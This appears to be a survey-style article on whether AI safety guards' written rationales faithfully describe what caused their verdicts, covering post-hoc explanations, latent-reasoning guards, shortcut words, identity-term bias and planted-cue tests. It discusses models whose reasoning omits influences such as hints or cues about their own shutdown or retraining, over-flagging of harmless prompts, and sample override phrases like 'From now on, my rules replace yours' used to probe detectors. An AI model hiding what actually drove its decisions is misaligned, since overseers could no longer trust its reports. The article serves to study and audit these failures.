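Forcing ARBITER's labels to follow its deliberation would remove the contradictions between them, but would probably also cause more mistakes. The annotators found that the deliberation favoured the correct side in about 80% of cases. On the full test set, this version of ARBITER wrongly flagged 13.48% of safe prompts and missed 13.98% of unsafe ones, so its labels would be right about 86% of the time on an evenly split sample. When the label departed from the deliberation, it was therefore probably right more often than wrong.

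## Reasons written after the verdict

When a guard writes its reasons before its verdict, every user has to wait for them, though nobody will read most of them. Some designers therefore put the verdict first and generate reasons only when an auditor or a user asks. Reasons written afterwards can't have caused the verdict, but they can still accurately describe what caused it, as a driver can correctly say afterwards why she braked.

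### Why the verdict comes first

The main motive for writing reasons after the verdict is speed. In tests by Sreedhar and colleagues, guards without reasoning took 0.019 seconds on average. Unrestricted reasoning added 170.7% to that time, and a one-sentence rationale added 34.9%.

*THINKGUARD* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) present guards that return a label and explain it only on request. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) presents CoLaGuard, which returns no reason. *REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, August 2026) presents a guard that leaves the explaining to a second network; an earlier version was called LatentGuard. Liu, Li and colleagues also timed all four guards and GuardReasoner, which writes its rationale before its label. The table gives milliseconds per input for the eight-billion-parameter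 versions.

| Guard | Time to verdict | Extra time for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 792 | None; the verdict time includes it |
| ThinkGuard | 38 | 1,453 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 34 | 1,159 |
| CoLaGuard | 59 | No explanation available |
| REALGUARD | 57 | 245 |

Suppose a service screens a million prompts a day and its auditors ask for a thousand explanations. At these speeds, GuardReasoner would need about 220 hours of computing time a day. REALGUARD would need about 16 hours for the verdicts and four minutes for the explanations.

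Putting the label first may also help accuracy a little. Wen and colleagues trained the same base model on 15,000 examples in both orders, and its accuracy was 81.2% with the label first and 78.1% with the explanation first. Lin and colleagues ran one trained guard in both orders on eight groups of tests, and the label-first order had the higher F1 in all eight. They suggest that the guard's own reasoning may distract it. However, the comparison is probably biased towards the label-first order, because they trained the guard to give the label first. After a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels, the explanation-first order did better in six of the eight groups. They still released a guard that gives the label first, without the extra training, mainly for speed and simplicity.

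### A guard that explains its own label

When one model writes the label y and then the explanation r for a policy and prompt x, the probability of its output is

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) × p(r | x, y).

Because the second factor contains y, the model can generate a justification for whatever label it has just written. The factor also contains x, and the model still has the hidden states it computed from the prompt. Information about what produced the label may therefore be available, but the model has to learn to use it.

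Wen and colleagues trained ThinkGuard from Llama Guard 3, using a dataset of labelled conversations called BeaverTails. They gave the correct labels to GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, which wrote critiques to justify them. ThinkGuard then learned to give the label in one turn and the critique in the next. During training, the critique always followed the correct label. In use, it follows ThinkGuard's own label, which may be wrong, so ThinkGuard will probably justify wrong labels in much the same way as correct ones.

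An example in the paper's appendix shows how a model can search for reasons after giving a label. A user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the assistant explains how. The DeepSeek model's output begins with the label "unsafe" and categories that include violence. The model then tries to work out why the conversation is unsafe and where violence comes in, and writes, "Maybe because fare evasion can sometimes lead to confrontations." This is an honest record of a search for a justification that began after the label was given.

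The critiques may still be good training material. ThinkGuard's average F1 over four test sets was 74.8, compared with 72.3 for a version trained on labels alone. Wen and colleagues did not score the explanations themselves against any standard. A table of capabilities lists ThinkGuard as able to explain its decisions, and the appendix compares sample outputs from other models.

Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard writes a short code for a risk category as its first token. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the system blocks the text if the probability of the chosen code reaches that threshold. Lin and colleagues say that the optional explanation that follows exposes the guard's underlying reasoning, but their experiments score only the labels.

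One of their examples shows that the explanation can stay the same when the decision changes. A shop's policy bans various goods, including "wildlife and hunting tools", and a user asks for three selling points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels. The guard assigns the request to the banned-goods category with a confidence of 0.67. Its explanation is that selling traps for wild animals could break wildlife protection laws, and it includes concerns about licensing and environmental rules that aren't in the policy. The team used a threshold of 0.5 for prompts in their experiments, and that threshold would block this request. An operator with a threshold of 0.7 would let it through, but the guard would output the same explanation, because the explanation is for the category and not the final decision.

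The team also argues that training on labels and explanations together guides the guard towards labels it can coherently justify. But the explanation part of the training starts from the correct label and measures how well the guard predicts the explanation that follows. It doesn't compare how well the guard could explain different labels, so it can affect the choice of label only indirectly, through the weights that labelling and explaining share.

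An engineer could test either guard by overwriting its label. Suppose the guard labels the column 3 request unsafe, and the engineer changes the label to "safe" and lets the guard continue. If it then argues just as fluently for "safe", its explanations can come from the prompt and the label alone, without any information about how it chose. If it instead warns that the request opens like an attack, some information about the original choice has reached the explanation.

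*SingGuard* (2026), which presents a guard from the Chinese company Ant Group, acknowledges this problem. The guard can open with "safe" or "unsafe", check the policy rule by rule, and then give a reviewed answer that may overturn the first. Its developers warn that, after ordinary training, the reasoning that follows the opening word "may simply rationalize that token". In a later stage of training, they reward correct final answers but exclude the opening word from the update. This should weaken the influence of the first answer, though the opening word is still in the guard's context when it generates its reasoning.

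SingGuard's hybrid mode stops after the first word if the guard is confident enough and otherwise continues into reasoning. To get reasons for a confident verdict, an auditor would have to run the prompt again in the slow mode. Those reasons would explain the second verdict, which might differ from the one that affected the user.

### Reasoning without words

CoLaGuard does the extra computation that writing a rationale would involve, but without producing the text. It uses latent reasoning, which means it feeds its hidden states back as input. It takes six such steps before it gives its labels, and at each step it blends the hidden state with a mixture of the words it would likely have written.

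Sai and colleagues began with a guard that wrote rationales, then replaced one more written step with a latent one at each stage of training. The finished guard matched GuardReasoner's F1 (83.78 against 83.77) and was 12.9 times as fast. Its F1 fell to 80.92 when the latent steps were removed, so they seem to help, though part of the drop may be because the guard had never worked without them.

A guard that outputs only labels avoids giving unfaithful reasons, but it leaves auditors nothing else to examine. Sai and colleagues warn that CoLaGuard may inherit biases from the rationales used in its training, and that these may be harder to detect than in a guard that writes out its reasoning. They also say that more causal experiments are needed to establish how each latent step contributes to the verdict.

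### A separate decoder for audits

REALGUARD also reasons in latent steps, with a maximum of six and an average of 1.6 in the largest version. The decoder, a separate language model with one billion parameters, writes the explanations. It receives the conversation text and the guard's latent states, but not the guard's label.

The decoder learned from GuardReasoner's training rationales, which GPT-4o had written to fit known labels. Liu, Li and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B to pick out the few sentences that best supported each label, then trained the decoder to produce them. They prevented this training from changing the guard, so it can't distort the guard's verdicts. But the decoder learns to give GPT-4o's reasons for the dataset's label, even where the guard disagrees with that label or agrees for another reason.

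The team scored the explanations in two ways, with Qwen3.5-27B as judge. For label recovery, the judge predicted the label from the explanation and the conversation, and the team compared this prediction with the dataset's label, not with the guard's verdict. Suppose the guard wrongly passes a threat and the decoder correctly indicates that the guard detected no harm. The judge will probably predict "safe", which lowers the score. If the decoder had described the threat as harmful, contradicting the guard, the score would have risen.

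To rate acceptability, the judge checks whether the explanation fits the conversation and gives enough support for a relevant judgement. Its instructions include the conversation and the explanation but not the guard's verdict, so it can't check whether the explanation matches the verdict. The judge accepted 86.45% of explanations for the three-billion-parameter guard and 87.73% for the eight-billion-parameter one. Human evaluators applied the same criteria to 386 explanations and agreed with the judge on 94.8% of them. This agreement supports using the score to measure plausibility, but not faithfulness.

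The most informative result comes from removing parts of the decoder's input.

| Decoder's input | Label recovery (F1) | Acceptable explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Text and latent states, 3 billion | 83.87 | 86.45% |
| Text and latent states, 8 billion | 83.86 | 87.73% |
| Latent states only, 3 billion | 81.42 | 38.13% |
| Latent states only, 8 billion | 82.07 | 58.95% |
| Text only | 82.25 | 83.75% |

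When the decoder saw only the text and had no access to the guard, the judge accepted 83.75% of its explanations. Adding the latent states raised this by 2.7 points for the smaller guard and 4.0 for the larger. So most of the headline score measures how well a language model can comment on a conversation. The results also come from single training runs, so gains of this size are somewhat uncertain.

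Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the latent states provide "additional decision-specific conditioning". That may be right, but the guard is also larger than the decoder and has already processed the conversation, so the gain may arise because its hidden states help the decoder understand the text better. One way to test this would be to give the decoder hidden states from a model as large as the guard that had never learned to screen prompts. If acceptability rose as much, the gain would have little to do with this guard's decisions.

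With latent states alone, the decoder could still indicate the right label fairly often, but its explanations frequently didn't fit the conversation. It seems to have recovered the verdict, or something close to it, without the details. A low acceptability score doesn't prove that these explanations were less faithful, though. The judge rejects explanations that focus on the wrong evidence, but such an explanation is faithful if the guard relied on that evidence.

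An explanation can sound acceptable yet reveal little about why a classifier made a mistake. In one example from the paper, a user asks, "Is digoxen fatal?" and the assistant answers that it is not. Digoxen looks like a misspelling of digoxin, a heart drug that can kill in overdose, and the reference label for the answer is harmful. The guard labels the answer unharmful, and the decoder's explanation is that it provides "factual information without any negative implications". An auditor can't tell from this explanation whether the guard failed to recognise the misspelt name, lacked the information that the drug was dangerous, or detected the danger but gave it too little weight. Liu, Li and colleagues say that the usefulness of their explanations for review doesn't establish that they are causally faithful.

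### Reconstructing a teacher's argument

Islam and colleagues presented LR-Guard in October 2026. It learns from their earlier guard, ARBITER, which writes a case for "safe", a case for "unsafe" and a deliberation. LR-Guard replaces this text with 32 special tokens after the prompt, eight for each case and 16 for the deliberation. It processes these tokens in one pass, then writes its label and evidence phrases. In batches of 50 prompts, LR-Guard took 61 milliseconds per prompt and ARBITER took 664.

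If an auditor asks for the reasoning, the system switches to a second adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the same underlying model. This adapter reads what the guard has stored about the prompt and the special tokens and writes out the three parts, which raises the total time to 145 milliseconds. Unlike with REALGUARD's decoder, errors in the adapter's reconstructed text also changed the guard's weights during training. The states behind the verdict therefore have to carry information that helps reproduce ARBITER's argument, but the verdict doesn't necessarily depend on that information.

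Islam and colleagues measured the semantic similarity between the reconstructed text and ARBITER's as the cosine between the two texts' embeddings. The average ranged from 0.83 to 0.89 across nine combinations of training and test data. One annotator compared the texts for 100 prompts and judged that the adapter had preserved the meaning of the "safe" case in 89%, the "unsafe" case in 95%, the deliberation in 84% and all three in 72%.

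Even a similarity of 1 would show only that the adapter had reproduced another guard's argument. For example, if ARBITER blocked the column 3 request because it could interfere with a computer, but LR-Guard allowed it, a perfect reconstruction would be an argument against LR-Guard's own verdict.

The training may encourage such contradictions. When the teacher, ARBITER, gives a wrong label, the team does not train LR-Guard to match that label or the hidden states of ARBITER's deliberation. The paper describes no exception for the reconstructed text, so the adapter may learn to repeat an argument for a verdict that the guard is learning to reject. In the annotator's sample, the reconstructed deliberation agreed with LR-Guard's label in 85% of cases.

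The similarity scores also lack a comparison with those of an adapter that reads only the prompt. ARBITER wrote its arguments from the prompt, in a fixed format, so another model trained on the same texts might imitate them fairly well without any information from the special tokens. REALGUARD's text-only result is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

Islam and colleagues provide good evidence that the hidden states at the special tokens affect the verdict. For each test prompt, they replaced these states at every layer with those from another prompt of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. The guard's confidence in the test prompt's correct label generally fell when the other prompt had the opposite label, and rose on average when it had the same label.

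The same-label result counts somewhat against the idea that these states hold an argument about the particular prompt. If states from a soup recipe make the guard more confident that the column 3 request is safe, the verdict can't require an argument about computer processes. The states may mostly pass on a general signal for "safe" or "unsafe". Some of the rise in confidence may also come from how the donors were chosen, since the guard had classified every donor prompt correctly, while the recipients could include prompts it had misclassified.

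The team measured only the probability of the label after each swap, not what the adapter would have written. The experiment therefore shows that the states influence the verdict, but not whether the reconstructed text describes that influence. If the adapter had still described the original prompt as safe after a swap made the guard call it unsafe, the text would have reflected the prompt rather than the decision.

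### Changing the states but not the prompt

A better test would keep the prompt fixed, change the guard's hidden states so that the verdict changes for a known reason, and check whether the explanation changes too. An engineer could start with "Skip the noise in column 3 and kill the process that is still running", which the guard passes. The engineer would then write several edited versions, record the guard's hidden states for each, and insert each set of states into a separate run on the original prompt. The decoder would receive the original text every time. The verdicts in the table are invented.

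| Source of the latent states | Verdict on the original prompt | What a faithful explanation would mention |
|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | Safe | A routine request |
| "Ignore" in place of "Skip" | Unsafe | An opening like an injection attack |
| "man" in place of "process" | Unsafe | A threat to a person |
| "column 7" in place of "column 3" | Safe | A routine request |

The second and third rows matter most because they have the same text and the same verdict but different reasons. A decoder that used only the text and the verdict would have no basis for giving different reasons. A decoder that gave the right reason in each case would be drawing on something more specific in the guard's states. The last row tests whether the decoder avoids presenting every change in the states as a reason for the verdict.

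REALGUARD suits this test because its decoder receives the text and the latent states separately. With LR-Guard, the engineer could repeat the team's swaps and then run the reconstruction adapter on the altered states. In both systems, the guard also reads the prompt directly when it gives its verdict, so some swaps won't change the verdict and will reveal little about explanations of it. Swaps between very different prompts may create combinations that never occur in normal use, which is a reason to begin with one-word edits.

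Passing would show that the explanations can reflect a difference as large as that between an attack phrase and a threat, though they might not reflect subtler ones. The usual scores couldn't detect even this. In the third row, a faithful explanation would mention a threat to a person, and a judge who saw only the original prompt would mark it as off target.

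## Influences on the verdict that the reasons leave out

If an engineer changes "Skip" to "Ignore" and a guard then blocks a request it used to pass, the engineer knows that the wording is one cause of the block, even if the guard's stated reason leaves it out. Repeating this test over many prompts shows how often stated reasons omit a known cause. The causes a guard is most likely to omit are shortcuts, features that often accompanied the unsafe label in training but don't themselves make a prompt unsafe.

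### How one word comes to carry a verdict

Suppose a training set has 500 safe and 500 unsafe prompts, and "ignore" occurs in 100 of them, 90 of which are unsafe. A guard that raises its unsafe score whenever "ignore" appears will be right about those 90 without using the rest of the prompt. The ten safe prompts weaken this association only slightly during training, and perhaps none of them resembles a request to ignore noise in a spreadsheet.

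Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, searched for such words with a measure called local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) × log [ p(y | w) / p(y) ],

where w is a word and y a label. Counting by prompts, "ignore" scores 0.09 × ln(0.9 / 0.5), or about 0.053. A word that occurs in only two prompts, both unsafe, scores about 0.001. The measure therefore picks out words that are both common and lopsided, which are the words a network gains most by using.

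In WildGuard's training data, the five items most strongly associated with the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". "Write", "Generate" and "Create" were associated with the harmful label. Language models wrote much of this data and tended to phrase safe prompts as questions and harmful ones as commands. The request about column 3 is a command, so a guard trained this way might be slightly more likely to label it harmful, apart from any effect of "ignore" or "kill". Highlighting single words would hardly reveal this, because the shortcut depends on the form of the sentence.

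To test whether words alone could change the verdict, the team combined up to 100 randomly chosen words associated with harm into meaningless strings, such as "controversial target from against". WildGuard and NVIDIA's NemoGuard generally rejected more of these strings as the number of such words grew, in contrast to strings of random vocabulary. These prompts are unrealistic, and how a guard should handle them is debatable, but they contain no intent to detect.

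A phrase's position, as well as its wording, can affect the verdict. *Safety Reconstructed* revealed prompts to several guards from left to right and recorded the unsafe probability along the way. In one XSTest prompt, the phrase "credit card details" dominated the verdict, and moving it could reverse the decision.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, formally state that a shortcut arises when a surface feature gives much more information about the label than the prompt's intent does. This can't literally happen in correctly labelled data, where the intent determines the label. In practice, the problem arises because the surface feature predicts the label almost as well as intent does and is easier to learn. Incorrect labels make the problem worse. *GLiGuard* (2026) found a benchmark prompt about how to "wipe out the competition" labelled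 harmful, and a guard trained on such labels would agree with them by reacting to the words.

Developers can look for shortcuts directly. After training its guard, *InjecGuard* tested it on each token in its vocabulary separately. A single token can't be an attack, so any token that the guard flagged revealed a bias. *InjecGuard* then used a language model to write 1,000 harmless texts containing those tokens and added the texts to the training data. This check finds tokens that trigger a flag by themselves, but would miss a pair such as "ignore" and "noise" that affects the verdict only in combination.

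Removing a shortcut can also lower recall. Tasawong and colleagues shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys its meaning but keeps its vocabulary, and subtracted a share of WildGuard's score for the shuffled version from its score for the original. At full strength against words associated with harm, this correction raised average precision over six test sets from 69.2% to 75.0% but cut recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. So some of WildGuard's correct blocks had relied on the same word associations as its false alarms, and a faithful explanation of those blocks would have had to mention that reliance.

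### Harmless prompts with alarming words

XSTest is the usual test for this fault. It has 250 harmless prompts, such as requests to kill Python processes, and 200 unsafe ones. Tasawong and colleagues report precision and recall for several guards on these prompts, and the share of harmless prompts flagged can be calculated from those figures.

| Guard | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
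|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77.0% | 2.8% |
| NemoGuard | 92.5% | 15.2% |
| ShieldGemma | 86.5% | 19.6% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 89.0% | 30.4% |

WildGuard did well on XSTest, but Tasawong and colleagues suggest that it may have passed many of the harmless prompts because they are phrased as questions. Those prompts contain nearly the same share of safe-associated words as WildGuard's harmless training prompts (29.4% against 33.0%). Phrasing can't fully explain the result, because XSTest's unsafe prompts contain even more of those words and WildGuard still caught most of them. Its precision was only 39.9% on ORBench, a set built to measure needless refusals, whose harmless prompts contain far fewer such words.

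Islam and Surdeanu also use XSTest to argue that LEG doesn't rely on superficial word cues. The large version of LEG trained on WildGuardMix reached an F1 of 92.91, and in most cases LEG flagged a smaller share of the harmless prompts than a comparison model trained only on labels for whole prompts. But WildGuard was also trained on WildGuardMix, so the similarity in phrasing between that dataset and XSTest may have helped LEG too.

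The corresponding test for prompt-injection detectors is NotInject, the set of harmless prompts published with *InjecGuard*. Li and colleagues ran five detectors on the 113 prompts that contain three trigger words each, then removed those words and ran the detectors again. The table shows the share of prompts each detector flagged.

| Detector | With trigger words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
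| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues call this causal evidence that surface words drive the rejections. That is true for ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2, since deleting the words removed most of their false alarms. Deepset's false alarms hardly changed, so something else in those prompts triggers them. An operator who believed that all five detectors "over-react to trigger words" would be wrong about at least one. As with other deletion tests, the resulting broken sentences may also have affected the scores.

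Shire and Kim (2026) show in *PIDS-Bench* that a good test score can hide the problem. One of their detectors had an F1 above 0.98 on ordinary test data, yet blocked about a third of a set of harmless, security-related prompts from public sources. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in normal use would be lower. None of their three trained detectors had a threshold that gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false positive rate of 10% or less on this set. At its most favourable threshold, their best neural detector flagged an average of 22.6% of the prompts over five training runs. A simple classifier, which only weighs words by how distinctive they are, flagged 24.1%. The similar figures suggest that the neural detector also relied heavily on vocabulary, though two systems can make a similar number of mistakes for different reasons.

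One remedy is to train on harmless prompts that look like attacks. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a guard whose developers paired harmful prompts with about 156,000 harmless twins that keep the topic and much of the vocabulary but change the purpose. In such pairs, "kill" no longer predicts the label. In Shire and Kim's tests, however, extra training of this kind nearly eliminated their detectors' false alarms on prompts written in a similar way, but left most of those on prompts from public sources. They did not test whether training on prompts more like the public ones would remove those too.

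Wording can also sway classifiers that work on hidden states. *The Illusion of Intent* tested linear probes that separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 (0.5 is chance). After the researchers altered the vocabulary that distinguished the two groups, AUROC fell below 0.10. If the probes had only lost their evidence, they would have scored about 0.5. Instead, they ranked the harmless prompt above the harmful one in most pairs, so the remaining or substituted words must have pushed their scores in the wrong direction.

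### Identity terms and dialect

The words that trigger a classifier can include nonviolent ones, such as the name of a group that people often insult. Researchers studied this in hate speech classifiers well before language-model guards existed. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites 2019 work by Maarten Sap and colleagues as part of the evidence that such classifiers reproduce the stereotypes of the people who labelled their training data.

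Their own audit covers three newer guards. They took web sentences that mention gender or regional origin and that at least one of four older filters had flagged. The table shows how often each guard flagged them.

| Guard | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These gaps are large, but they don't show that the identity term caused the verdict. One of the older filters, a list of sexual terms, matched 76.8% of the transgender sentences and 48.5% of the cisgender ones, so the two groups differed in more than the identity they mentioned. The same problem affects the most extreme result. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences that mention Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions, but the list of sexual terms matched 99.3% of the Central American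 sentences. Isolating the effect of the identity term would require swapping it while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged.

Many of the flags look mistaken. In a sample of 500 sentences, the annotators would have kept 91.3% of the sentences that the guards flagged. However, there were only two annotators, and the team had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

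Dialect is harder to test by swapping words, because it runs through a whole sentence. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes a study by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models made fairly positive statements about African Americans when a prompt named the group, but negative judgements when only the dialect of a text implied it. It also reports that reward models, which score text during the training of other models, often rate African American Language lower. Neither result concerns guards, but both are relevant to explanations. A developer who asked a language model like those in the study about African Americans would get a reassuring answer that missed the influence of dialect. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, found that they both over-moderated and under-moderated linguistic variations and hate speech against particular groups.

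A classifier can also use a topic as a shortcut. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) found that political themes had the strongest association with false alarms about toxicity, and argues that filtering keywords alone won't solve this. When the shortcut is a topic, there may be no single word that a rationale could mention.

### A reason that misdescribes the shortcut

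Suppose a guard blocks the request about column 3 because of the word "Ignore", and outputs the rationale, "The user is attempting to override the assistant's instructions." This rationale identifies roughly the right part of the prompt but misstates its meaning. It also omits that the same request would have passed with "Skip" instead.

In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied guards that judge images together with text. They use the term "safety attribution hallucination" for the visible half of this error, in which a rationale refers to something that is really in the input but misinterprets its bearing on safety. They found that unsupported rationales were widespread, and not consistently rarer in larger or more accurate models. A reader can catch this kind of error by comparing the rationale with the input. Detecting the influence of "Ignore"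 requires an experiment, and a guard could learn to write well-grounded rationales while that influence remained.

The false rationale could arise in two ways. The guard may treat "Ignore" as a sign of an attempt to override instructions and block the request for that reason. The rationale would then describe a real step but omit what triggered it. Or the word may raise the score directly, and the guard may mention overriding only because such language usually follows unsafe verdicts. An engineer could help tell which is happening by trying a prompt that asks for an override without any trigger word, such as "From now on, my rules replace yours." If the guard passes it, the guard probably isn't detecting overriding.

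### Planting a cue and reading the reason

The planted-cue test turns this kind of experiment into a rate. The tester runs the model on a set of inputs, adds a cue that shouldn't matter, and runs it again. The tester then takes the cases in which the answer changed and counts how many of the stated reasons acknowledge the cue:

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reason acknowledges the cue / all changed answers.

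Turpin and colleagues (2023) made the test well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models often chose A and gave a plausible argument for it. Of 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, one mentioned the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The six kinds of hint included a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint an average of 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

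These figures depend on how acknowledgement is scored. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) includes the cue "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C" and counts any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford as acknowledgement. A model that wrote "The professor's view is irrelevant, so I will work this out myself" and then chose C because of the professor would get credit for acknowledging the cue. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored open reasoning models by two methods and got acknowledgement rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. For hints based on a user's opinion, the methods differed by 43 percentage points. Comparing rates from different papers is therefore risky, and these higher figures don't yet show that newer models are more candid.

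*Lie to Me* also found that what a model acknowledges in its reasoning can differ greatly from what it acknowledges in its final answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this difference. A guard that reasons at length but shows users only a one-sentence reason may therefore leave out an admission it made in its reasoning.

Mentioning a factor doesn't show that it affected the decision. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) changed one element of a scenario at a time and compared the models' decisions with their rationales. When the researchers raised a stated probability, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of rationales but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. Other edits changed decisions without appearing in the rationales. The researchers caution that a changed number is easier to name than a change in the prose, so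 the models may not be especially bad at noticing the less obvious edits.

### Safety judges, and the missing test on guards

Nobody seems to have published a planted-cue test on a dedicated guard. Islam and colleagues observed in July 2026 that guards that write out their reasoning generally come without any analysis of whether that reasoning is faithful. The nearest evidence is from general-purpose models used as judges.

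Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three models judge whether 1,520 fixed responses were safe. In some runs they added a cue, telling the judge that its scores would lead to the judged model's retraining, shutdown or release to millions of people. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 flagged 33.1% of one group of subtly harmful responses when it was given no cue, and 23.3% when the cue mentioned release. The team found no acknowledgement of the cue in this judge's reasoning across the 4,560 judgements it made with one.

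Both parts of this result call for some caution. On a second set of prompts, the cue about release made the same judge flag slightly more of every kind of response, not fewer. The judge also sampled its words at random, so some verdicts would have changed between runs without any cue. The team searched the judge's reasoning for a list of expressions that includes "production", "permanently" and "consequence". Thousands of passages about drugs, weapons and fraud would surely contain some of these by chance, so a count of exactly zero raises doubts about whether the search worked.

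*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a firmer result on a task further from safety. Its judges chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason, a format close to that of a guard that returns a verdict and a rationale. The team attached invented labels to the texts, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped them. The shift in the table is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first text.

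| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: date mentioned | Creative writing: shift | Creative writing: date mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The date often appeared in Gemma's and Qwen's explanations when they judged factual answers but almost never when they judged stories, although it influenced both. This may be because a recent date is a respectable reason to prefer a factual answer but not a story. If explanations mainly include influences that sound respectable, a guard's rationale might well include the influence of a suspicious opening phrase but not that of a dialect. These are older models, and each test used only 100 pairs of texts, but the drop in mentions from 57% to 5% is too large to dismiss as noise.

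Running the test on a guard would require one change in method. With four answer options, testers can estimate random changes from how often the answer moves to an option that the hint didn't suggest. A guard chooses only between "safe" and "unsafe", so testers need a control edit instead. Suppose a guard passes 980 harmless office requests that begin with "Skip". It blocks 120 of them when "Ignore" replaces "Skip", and 20 when the control word, "Omit", does. Roughly 100 of the 120 blocks are then due to something particular about "Ignore".

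The tester would also have to decide what counts as acknowledging the cue, because here the cue is part of the text the guard is supposed to judge.

| Rationale for the block | Mentions the cue? | Acknowledges its influence? |
|---|---|---|
| "Requests that open with 'Ignore' are often attacks." | Yes | Yes |
| "'Ignore the noise' attempts to override the assistant's instructions." | Yes | Partly; it presents a misreading as a fact |
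| "The user wants to disrupt a running computer system." | No | No |

Both rationales would pass a keyword search, but an operator who wanted to know why harmless requests were failing would learn much more from the first.

### What silence about a cue means

These tests check whether a rationale identifies what changed the verdict, which is what the operator wants to know. They don't need to establish that the guard is dishonest. A cue can change an answer without being available to the model when it describes itself. For example, a word might raise the unsafe score in an early layer and leave nothing behind that the model can put into words. Calling the model dishonest would then be unfair, but its rationale would still omit what changed the verdict. Unavailability also isn't always the reason for an omission. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports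 that models trained on examples struggled to state factors that they had correctly identified as influential.

A more serious objection is that an omission is not a false statement. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions the hint. Any readable explanation omits most of what a network computed, so an omission alone can't make it unfaithful. Leaving out a word worth 0.01 of the score, for example, does no harm. But the planted-cue test counts only cases in which the cue changed the answer. A user who reads that the request might "disrupt a running computer system" will remove the part about the process, keep "Ignore", and be blocked again. The rationale may contain no false sentence about the prompt, but it misleads the user about what to change. If the guard introduces it with "I blocked this because", that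 claim is misleading too.

Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation group METR, argue in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring even if it omits simple hints. A model can copy a hinted answer without any working, so the hint need not appear in the text. An influence that takes several steps to use is more likely to appear. So a guard's rationale may well mention a policy exception that the guard has to work through, but it may omit a trigger word, which can affect the verdict without any working.

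Results from multiple-choice questions may also not apply to guards. A hint such as "the answer is C" gives the model a complete answer, whereas "Ignore" only makes one of two labels more likely. Solutions to exam questions are also long enough for a hint to come up, while a guard may write a single sentence. The work on judges answers part of this objection, since those models chose between two options, gave short reasons and still said little about the cues. But it can't show how often guards would mention a cue, because guards are trained on teacher-written rationales and general-purpose judges are not. That training could make guards mention cues even less, because a teacher that justifies a known label has no reason to mention a shortcut in another model.

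### Training models to describe their own influences

If models don't report their influences unprompted, developers can try to train them to. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) did this for ordinary text classification. The researchers identified a word that influenced each prediction, such as "hate" in a tweet classified as negative, and trained the model to give that word when asked for its reason. In the running example, this method would train the guard to answer "Ignore", even though that looks odd, whereas a teacher model would have supplied "kill". A single word is a poor answer, though, when either of two words would be enough to produce the verdict, or when the influence is the form of the sentence.

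*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses a broader reward. A second model, the simulator, reads the first model's reasoning and predicts what it would answer if the input were different, for example without the cue. The reasoning is rewarded when it makes this prediction accurate. In one example, a user's opinion leads the model to answer "no" to a moral question. After training, its reasoning first makes the case for "yes", then states that it is deferring to the user, and then answers "no". Training improved the explanation without changing the answer. Similarly, a guard trained this way might write that a request is routine but opens like an attack and still block it, though the operator would then know what to fix.

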